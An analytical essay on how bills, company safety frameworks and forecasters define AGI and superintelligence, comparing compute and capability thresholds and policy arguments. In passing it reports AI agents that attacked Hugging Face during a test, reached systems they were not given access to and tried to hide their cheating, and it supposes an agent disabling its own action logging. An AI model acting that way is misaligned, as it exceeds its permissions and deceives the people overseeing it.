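According to Roll Call, the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions. A system could have one of these characteristics without being superintelligent, so this ban might cover more systems than the main one.

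Deception is the clearest example. Some interrogators in Jones and Bergen's Turing test mistook ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, for the human. If any capacity to deceive humans is enough, ELIZA has a precursor characteristic of superintelligence.

The sponsors presumably mean systems that deceive the people supervising them. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July tried to hide their cheating, as Axios notes. That is a much better reason for concern than a chatbot passing for human in a game. A workable definition would have to state whom the system deceives, about what, and how reliably.

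Self-modification also needs to be interpreted carefully. Casar told reporters that the bill targets "recursive self-improvement", which Common Dreams explains as AI models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. A coding agent that edits its own notes file modifies its functions in a small way, but it is far from being able to build a more advanced version of itself.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

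Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, S. 2938, on 29 September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It was still only a proposal in February 2026, when AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, copied its entry on the bill. Like the Sanders-Casar bill, it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

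Under S. 2938, artificial superintelligence is AI that exhibits, or that someone can easily modify to exhibit, all of these characteristics:

- It can work "autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time in open-ended environments" in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks", including decision-making, learning and adapting.
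- It might be able to change or enhance its own functions in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight".

This definition is closer to what the arguments for AI risk require, because ability alone doesn't satisfy it. A system that answered every question brilliantly but did nothing between questions would not qualify. Carlsmith's argument likewise depends on a system that plans and acts. The self-modification clause is easier to meet than it looks, because "plausibly" is a broad term. For example, an agent that can edit its own harness could plausibly switch off the part that logs its actions. The autonomy clause doesn't specify how many hours count as a long stretch.

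The vagueness matters less than it would in the Sanders-Casar bill, because S. 2938 doesn't ban superintelligence. Its duties apply to every "advanced" system, defined as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of those systems must join a testing program at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and the model itself on request. Developers who refuse may not release the system and face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill mentions superintelligence only when it describes the program's research, which would help Congress judge how likely AI systems are to reach it and would prepare options that include nationalisation.

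The program would also estimate how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident", such as a loss of control. The definition of a loss-of-control scenario is extremely broad. It includes any behaviour "contrary to its instruction or programming", so a chatbot that writes 600 words when a user asked for 500 has escaped control. Testers would have to separate such cases from serious ones themselves. (A wider AI proposal described by Sen. Blackburn's office would set up a program with the same name in the same department.)

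### A law that uses "AGI" without defining it

Section 1535 of the US defence act for fiscal 2026 is law, unlike either bill. Congress enacted it on 18 December 2025, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025). It ordered the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee of senior officials by 1 April 2026 to prepare for future AI.

The committee must make policy for systems "more advanced than any existing advanced artificial intelligence systems", including ones that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It must also study which technologies could lead to AGI and whether adversaries are pursuing it, then report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

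The section defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem", but not "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). The text implies that Congress thought AGI was still in the future in December 2025, but doesn't indicate what would count as reaching it. The committee could use Google DeepMind's definition or the one in OpenAI's charter, and its report's conclusions about how close AGI is might depend on which it chose.

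This is tolerable in a law that only requires officials to consider something, but it would be a serious defect in one that imposed a ban or released money when AGI arrived. Microsoft and OpenAI ran into this problem with their contract.

### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold avoids the question of what intelligence is. It depends on how many arithmetic operations a developer used to train a model. For a language model, a common estimate is

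training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are a model's internal numbers, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in its training text. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models in Jones and Bergen's Turing test, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took roughly 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which falls between the thresholds now in use or under discussion.

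| Threshold | Where it comes from | What happens above it | LLaMa-3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | European Commission guidelines on the EU's AI Act | The Commission treats a model that can generate language, images or video as general-purpose | Above |
| 10²⁵ | The AI Act itself | The law presumes "systemic risk", which brings extra duties | Above |
| 10²⁵ | The Sanders-Casar bill, according to Landes | Development pauses until federal rules are ready | Above |
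| 10²⁶ | S. 2938 | The developer must join the testing program | Below |

Landes' figure for the Sanders-Casar bill needs some caution, because neither of the sponsors' descriptions includes a number.

The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". This is roughly general intelligence, without any comparison to people. Under the European rules, training compute above 10²³ operations is only an indication that a model meets this definition. A model trained with ten times as many operations is still not general-purpose if all it can do is turn speech into text.

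A developer can also dispute the presumption of systemic risk above 10²⁵, and the Commission can decide that a model below that threshold poses such a risk. S. 2938 allows neither, because the 10²⁶ figure is its definition of an advanced system. The Secretary of Energy can change that definition only if Congress passes a resolution approving the new one.

These thresholds are useful mainly because a company can estimate the total computation before it starts training, and an inspector with access to its records can check it afterwards. But the total doesn't measure what the model can do.

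A compute threshold becomes a worse guide to a model's abilities as training becomes more efficient. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, it falls by a factor of ten in around 27 months (log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 halvings). An ability that needs 10²⁶ operations today might then need only 10²⁵, and a model with that ability would fall outside S. 2938. The halving time could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 14 months, and the estimate uses data from before reasoning models.

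As companies spend more on training, more models exceed any fixed threshold. Over time, the threshold covers more models that are no longer remarkable and misses more remarkable small ones. Lowering it leaves fewer dangerous models uncovered but covers even more ordinary ones.

More training compute doesn't always produce a better model, even at the same company. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at most things. A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers, which gives the small model some of the large one's ability with much less training compute. Letting a model reason for longer, or giving it a better harness, improves its results without adding to its training compute.

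A law also has to specify which operations count. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same 10²⁶ figure as S. 2938 but explicitly includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). S. 2938 refers only to the computing power with which a system "was trained". Reinforcement learning now accounts for a large share of the total for some models, so whether S. 2938 covers a developer near the threshold could depend on how "trained" is interpreted.

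### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold depends on whether a system can do a specific dangerous thing. AI companies have written most of these thresholds into their own safety frameworks. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new attacks on well-defended targets given only a broad goal.

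OpenAI said in August 2026 that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. In *Path to Astra*, on 1 September, it named Astra as its first model to do so, and it restricted access to the model's full hacking abilities. The designation doesn't require general intelligence. A small program that could only break into computers would reach the same level, although it would fall below compute thresholds.

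Anthropic has thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its CB-2 threshold, which concerns *novel* chemical and biological weapons. The Sanders-Casar bill's list of precursors also includes the capacity to "uplift" weapons design. If Roll Call's account reflects the final wording, the bill might ban a model that is below Anthropic's own threshold.

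These thresholds relate more directly to the harm than compute or general intelligence does, but they are harder to apply. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers gave it a poor harness. Testing also can't begin until the model exists, and the attack on Hugging Face happened *during* a test. A company that writes the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result is judging itself. According to Roll Call, Casar objected that relying on companies' own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry".

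S. 2938 handles part of this problem sensibly. It uses compute to decide which systems the government tests, and it uses the tests to find out what those systems can do. A compute threshold works reasonably well for choosing what to test, since the developer of a harmless model that is included only has to spend some time and do some paperwork. The small specialised hacking program would still not be tested, though.

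### GPT-6 Astra under each definition

The verdicts below are for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model in autumn 2026, and are given as if the bills were in force. "Undecidable" means that the public evidence doesn't support a verdict either way.

| Definition | Verdict on Astra | Deciding or missing fact |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders-Casar summary: "match or exceed" across "a broad range" | Covered, if "human" means an ordinary adult | Undecidable against specialists without results such as GDPval's for Astra |
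| Sanders-Casar release: "exceeds" across "most domains" | Undecidable | Which people to compare it with, and results from a fair sample of domains |
| Sanders-Casar: able to destroy or disempower humanity | Not covered | Nobody has shown that Astra could do this |
| Sanders-Casar: precursor characteristics | Undecidable | How much deception, weapons help or self-modification is enough |
| Sanders-Casar pause: above 10²⁵ operations | Almost certainly covered | Astra's training total |
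| S. 2938, advanced system: above 10²⁶ operations | Undecidable, but probably covered | Astra's training total |
| S. 2938, superintelligence | Undecidable | How long Astra can work alone on open-ended projects, and its results across most domains |
| Section 1535: "artificial general intelligence" | Undecidable | A definition |
| EU, general-purpose model | Covered | Astra writes, codes and does mathematics |
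| EU, systemic risk: above 10²⁵ operations | Almost certainly covered | Astra's training total |
| OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity | Covered | OpenAI's own designation |
| Anthropic's CB-2 threshold for weapons | Not covered | The threshold applies only to Anthropic's models |

OpenAI stopped publishing the number of operations used to train its models with GPT-4 in 2023. Since Meta passed 10²⁵ operations in 2024 with a much weaker model, it would be very surprising if Astra had used fewer. Whether Astra passed 10²⁶ is less certain, but OpenAI knows the figure and a regulator could require the company to disclose it.

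Results across many domains would take longer to collect. Someone would have to choose the domains, recruit people for comparison and pay for the grading, much as OpenAI did on a smaller scale for GDPval. Astra's time horizon is also unknown.

Testing AI systems cannot determine which humans a bill refers to or what Congress means by AGI. If lawmakers leave those questions open, judges and officials will have to answer them, possibly after a company has spent billions of dollars on a model.

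### "Super intelligence" as an official name for AI

On 22 September 2026, the day before Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. He said US documents would now use "super" instead, and Common Dreams reports that he had directed his administration to make the change.

A president can't amend a statute this way, so if a law defines "artificial superintelligence", that definition still applies whatever officials call AI elsewhere. The new usage causes difficulty in documents that use the term without defining it. Until now, an official who read "superintelligence" in a policy paper could assume it meant a machine far beyond human ability, but under the new usage it could mean something as simple as a spam filter.

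The ambiguity affected the debate almost immediately. Trump told the assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence." Casar replied that superintelligence could kill countless people and that Trump wanted to encourage it. Common Dreams suggested that Trump was unaware of the term's technical meaning. If so, he was promising to support AI in general, while Casar was criticising him for supporting the kind of machine the bill would ban.

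Applying the new usage to the bill itself would rename its Department of Artificial Intelligence the Department of Super Intelligence, even though the department's job is to prevent superintelligence from ever existing. Drafters could avoid this by using a neutral label, such as "covered system", for the systems they want to restrict and putting the whole test in its definition.

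## How the threshold changes the policy argument

A definition of intelligence can determine which systems a law covers, but not whether the law is a good idea. People who agree on whether AI has met a threshold still use that judgment to support opposite policies. Each side also relies on an assumption, often unstated, about what will happen next.

### One verdict, opposite conclusions

Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to the view that if today's AI meets a weak threshold for general intelligence, that is a sign that danger is near. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer the question with "You could call it that if you'd like." They think reaching humanlike generality might take only a little more scale, since human brains seem broadly similar to chimpanzee brains but are three to four times larger. It might instead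 take four more breakthroughs, and they say nobody knows which of these is true.

The alarming conclusion follows only if today's systems are close to meeting a stronger threshold. Meeting a weak one doesn't show that they are, though it does rule out one reason for calm, which was that each machine could do only one kind of task.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, draw nearly the opposite conclusion. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, they say it isn't crazy to describe OpenAI's 2025 model o3 as AGI, as the economist Tyler Cowen had done. But they think the label should change nothing for businesses or governments. A better version of o3 would be superhuman at chess, because it could download a chess engine, but it would probably still fail badly at many ordinary tasks.

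They assume that capability and power are separate. Capability is how well a system solves the tasks it is given, while power is its ability to change its surroundings, which depends on what people let it do. If people control a system's power, an increase in its capability need not be dangerous.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a problem for this view, because the agents got into systems that nobody had given them access to. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the testers built an insecure environment, and they do recommend standard security measures, such as giving a system only the access its task requires. But capability still matters, because how secure the environment has to be depends on how good the system is at breaking out.

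The same split appears among people who think AI is still far from a strong threshold. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that there is time. They note that factories took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show large productivity gains, because owners had to redesign whole buildings around electric power. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor don't try to plan for what might follow a world of advanced AI, because they expect people to be better able to prepare once that world exists.

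This argument assumes that harm occurs only as fast as people adopt the technology. That is reasonable for job losses or bad medical software, but less reasonable for a system that does damage while its developer is still testing it, before it has any customers.

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, also thinks superintelligence hasn't arrived, but wants governments to act before it does. In July 2026 the group proposed slowing research so that superintelligence comes no earlier than 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group expects progress to accelerate sharply once AI systems automate AI research, leaving too little time to write rules.

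Suppose a law takes three years to pass and take effect, and lawmakers start when AI reaches human level. The law is seven years early if superintelligence follows ten years later, and two years late if it follows after one year. The result depends on how long AI takes to get from human level to superintelligence, which the two camps disagree about, and not on the date of AGI.

Acting early can also do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor think drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. Its main dangers would then be familiar ones such as inequality, they argue, and concentrating control over AI would make society less resilient.

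Rejecting one side's picture of AI also doesn't commit anyone to the other side's policies. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls Narayanan and Kapoor's view deeply wrong, but says their policy conclusions may be correct for other reasons. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport doesn't believe in the threat of superintelligence at all, but he still wants AI companies to be more cautious because he blames their pursuit of superintelligence for avoidable damage.

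### The expert forecast of 2050

A politician who wants to wait can argue that there is time by citing a survey in which the median expert expects AGI in 2050, while one who wants to act quickly can cite Metaculus, whose median for weakly general AI is in 2028. Much of the gap between the two forecasts comes from their different definitions.

The 2050 figure is from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey conducted in April and May. To count as AGI, a commercial system must do both of the following:

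- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

If there were 100 such occupations and a system met the standard in 99 of them, it would not qualify. Neither would one that did everything brilliantly at six times the cost of a person. (A footnote to the same survey defines AGI differently, by the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.)

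The date is also conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist by this definition before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Treating these medians as one person's forecast, the overall chances are

by 2039: 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%

by 2050: 0.8 × 0.50 = 40%.

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median is around 2057. Saying that experts expect AGI by 2050 therefore makes the forecast sound earlier than it is. But the forecast also includes a one-in-five chance of arrival by 2039, on a very demanding definition, which people overlook when they say it gives us decades.

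The survey question was about when more than half of the panel will *agree* that AGI exists, which could be later than when it first exists if experts are slow to recognise it. Questions about what a panel will say are easy to misread. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its report on the panel's first survey after a critic, titotal, found an error of this kind.

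### Difference in meaning and difference in belief

The same survey asked experts when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. Their median answer was 2030, about twenty years earlier than their median for AGI. The two forecasts are consistent because the questions set very different thresholds.

Superforecasters, who have unusually good prediction records, also answered the software question and gave 2028, while members of the public gave 2037. All three groups were asked about the same threshold, so their answers differ mostly because their beliefs do. An early result suggests that the experts may have been too cautious. Their median forecast for the longest such time horizon by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes by 8 May.

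*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay in Asterisk written jointly by Narayanan, Kapoor and *AI 2027* authors, uses "strong AGI" for systems that can do virtually everything people can do, as well as top humans but faster and cheaper. The two groups clearly disagree about when such systems will arrive. Three *AI 2027* authors gave median forecasts of 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

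Forecasters at Sentinel used a still stronger definition in 2026, asking when AI would be much better than the best human at *every* cognitive task, and their median answer was 2039. At face value, they expect superintelligence eleven years before the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect AGI. The difference in definitions can't explain this gap, because any system that met Sentinel's standard would already exceed human professionals. Sentinel assumed no slowdown or catastrophe, which makes its date somewhat earlier, but the two groups probably also disagree about the pace of progress.

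| Forecaster | Threshold | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes four tests | 2028 |
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | 2030 |
| Three authors of *AI 2027*, in Asterisk | Strong AGI | 2030, 2033 and 2035 |
| Sentinel | Much better than the best human at every cognitive task, if nothing slows progress | 2039 |
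| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | Better than top professionals in every non-physical occupation, if this happens before 2100 | 2050 |

"AGI" can also refer either to what AI *could* do or to what it does. On Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027. His post *My AI Opinions* separately considers the "diffusion gap", the time between AGI's arrival and AI actually doing half of those jobs. Two people could agree on both dates and still appear to disagree by years if one uses "AGI" for the capability and the other for its adoption.

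Asking all forecasters to use one definition is the best way to find out what they really disagree about. FutureSearch attempted this by tracking several well-known forecasters' predictions about AI that can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people. It admits that this definition fits some of their forecasts only loosely, so even here a change in one person's forecast over time is more informative than a gap between two people's forecasts.

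### The case for dropping the term

The confusion over "AGI" may be a reason to stop using the term. Milton Mueller, who studies technology policy, calls AGI an empty construct. His criticism is fairer when someone announces AGI without defining it than as a claim about every definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition may be arbitrary, but it is fairly precise about what would count as AGI.

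Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to AGI as a *goal* for AI research. One of them, Margaret Mitchell (a different researcher from Melanie Mitchell), says in Tech Policy Press' *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* that the term doesn't have a very concrete meaning and works as a narrative that lets people put their own interests first. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI when the term appeared, raises an older complaint in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* She says the term cast people working on narrower problems as less serious, although some of that work later helped the whole field. These objections give funders good reason to ask what a project is for, but they don't show that general systems won't arrive or that nobody should prepare for them.

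Narayanan and Kapoor have the most detailed argument against treating AGI as a milestone. The Manhattan Project had a real one, they say, because nobody could miss a nuclear explosion and its consequences were immediate. They expect AGI to have neither property, and they find a flaw in each of three ways to define it:

- **By its effects on the world:** the result depends partly on what society allows. An AI can't outperform a medical researcher if nobody lets it run experiments on people, however capable it is.
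- **By how it works inside:** researchers can't easily observe whether a system understands or reasons as people do.
- **By its behaviour on tests:** companies can train systems to do well on a test without making them useful. One Metaculus question defines "human-machine intelligence parity" by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave this a 95% chance by 2040, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider the definition so watered down that the forecast says little about AI's effects.

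They go further and call superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, incoherent, partly because intelligence can't be measured on a single scale. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this, and the argument about scales seems weak. One athlete can beat another in all ten events of a decathlon even if there is no single scale of athletic ability. In the same way, a machine could outperform everyone at nearly every task.

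Their better argument is that we should compare AI with people who are *using* AI, since people have always extended their abilities with tools. They concede that this doesn't help in chess, where a person can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they think few important fields are like chess. Evidence could show that last claim to be false.

### Why some people keep a threshold

Yudkowsky and Soares also avoid the terms "AGI" and "human-level", so the two camps' disagreement about whether AI will kill everyone doesn't depend on those terms. They think the argument for danger doesn't need an exact line. Computers didn't reach human-level chess on any particular day, but they had passed that level by the time they could easily beat the world champion.

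They do keep the term "superintelligence" for AI that leaves individuals and whole groups of people unable to compete in any field of practical importance. But they think an AI only somewhat smarter than people might be able to cause human extinction, so they don't treat superintelligence as the point where danger starts. This is a fair reply to anyone who says that a risk can't be real until someone defines it, though it is less useful to an official who has to decide which projects to stop.

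People can also use AGI as a planning marker, by describing it in advance and agreeing to reconsider if it arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor accept such a marker in the joint essay, where they say that if developers build and deploy strong AGI within a decade, their own view will have failed or stopped being useful. This is compatible with their claim that a company's announcement of AGI is no reason to act, because the marker depends on what systems can do, not on what a company calls them.

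A marker can help decide between the two camps only if they expect different results. In 2025 both thought AI might match or beat expert humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, perhaps including ARC-AGI-3, so GPT-6 Astra's results on that test don't favour either camp. Both also said AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029, so failures at that task won't settle the matter either.

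Without a shared marker, a difference in wording can look like a real disagreement. *Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer?* cites an interview in which Narayanan describes future AI systems that chief executives could consult on most or all of their big decisions. The essay objects that such systems would be AGI or close to it, whatever he calls them. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) use the idea of AGI for broader planning. They ask what institutions would let people keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, and what security arrangements between rival powers would give those institutions time to develop.

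Many policies don't need an AGI threshold. The joint essay supports independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and keeping current AI from controlling critical systems on its own. Its authors disagree much more about measures that make sense only if superintelligence is possible and close.

### A statement with a loose threshold

One such measure is a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, along with strong public support. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, called for this in its Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025. The unusually broad group of signatories includes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser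 Susan Rice. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatures.

The signatories may not all have had the same kind of AI in mind. According to Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the statement's introduction describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), changes "essentially all" to "most". A system that beat everyone at 60% of cognitive tasks and did badly at the rest would be superintelligence under the press release's definition but not under the introduction's.

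News reports loosened the definition further. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described AI "vastly more capable than humans", and Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) described AI that outperforms the best human minds.

Supporters think this looseness is acceptable. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the institute, argues that people could rightly demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Scott Alexander similarly argues for stating a shared aim first and working out specific plans later. Such a statement also shows people who privately oppose a race to superintelligence that many others oppose it too, which may make it easier for them to speak up.

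The drawback appears when someone has to turn the statement into law. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (Shapira), Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, says a legal definition would end up banning systems we want. He imagines a system that has solved all the outstanding problems in mathematics, speeds up AI research and reasons about law better than anyone. He expects something like it by roughly 2030 and doubts that it would pose the dangers Tegmark fears. He also points out that researchers have to build at least parts of a superintelligence to find out whether it is safe. Allowing only one approved group to do this would give that group a monopoly, which could itself be dangerous.

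Tegmark replies that the law needn't define superintelligence. A regulator could list the harms society won't accept and make each company show that its system is unlikely to cause them. He compares this to nuclear power. He says a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it can build a reactor.

This seems better than a statutory definition of superintelligence, and it brings the proposal closer to the capability thresholds that AI companies already use. But Tegmark would apply the rules to any system that "plausible experts" think could cause harm, so someone would still have to decide which experts are plausible and how much harm is enough to trigger them. Ball worries that established industries would get job losses added to the list of harms and use the regulator to block useful technology.

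### Evidence that wording matters

The two descriptions of the Sanders-Casar bill show that wording affects which systems a law would cover. But Congress hasn't passed the bill, so nobody has seen how companies would respond to either version. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft is better evidence that a definition can affect behaviour, because the companies negotiated over who would judge whether AGI had arrived and what would happen to their money when it did.

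The evidence about public opinion is more limited. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 64% of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, while 5% supported the current lack of regulation. Tegmark summarised this as 95% of Americans not wanting a race to superintelligence. His figure counts everyone who didn't choose the status quo, presumably including people with no opinion, and is 31 points higher than the share who agreed with the statement. The poll shows that a cautious proposal is popular, but it can't show how people would have responded to a different wording.

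Ball said he would have stayed silent if the statement had simply opposed ever building superintelligence, because he objected to its "until proven safe" condition. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and had assumed the condition was there to win over people like Ball. Zvi doubts that Ball would have kept quiet.

Earlier open letters offer a rough comparison. In March 2023 the same institute asked for a six-month pause in training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", a much more specific threshold, and AI companies ignored it. Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That statement had no threshold, but they probably signed it more because it didn't ask their companies to stop anything than because of its wording.

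Other factors may also explain the number and range of signatures on the 2025 statement. A commenter on *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, who had been privately sharing the statement, thinks some major signatories were already certain before the commenter received it. The claim that a loose threshold won the statement wider support is plausible but untested. To test it, a pollster would have to describe the same ban to randomly chosen groups, telling one that it covers AI better than all humans at "most" cognitive tasks and another that it covers AI better at "essentially all" of them.
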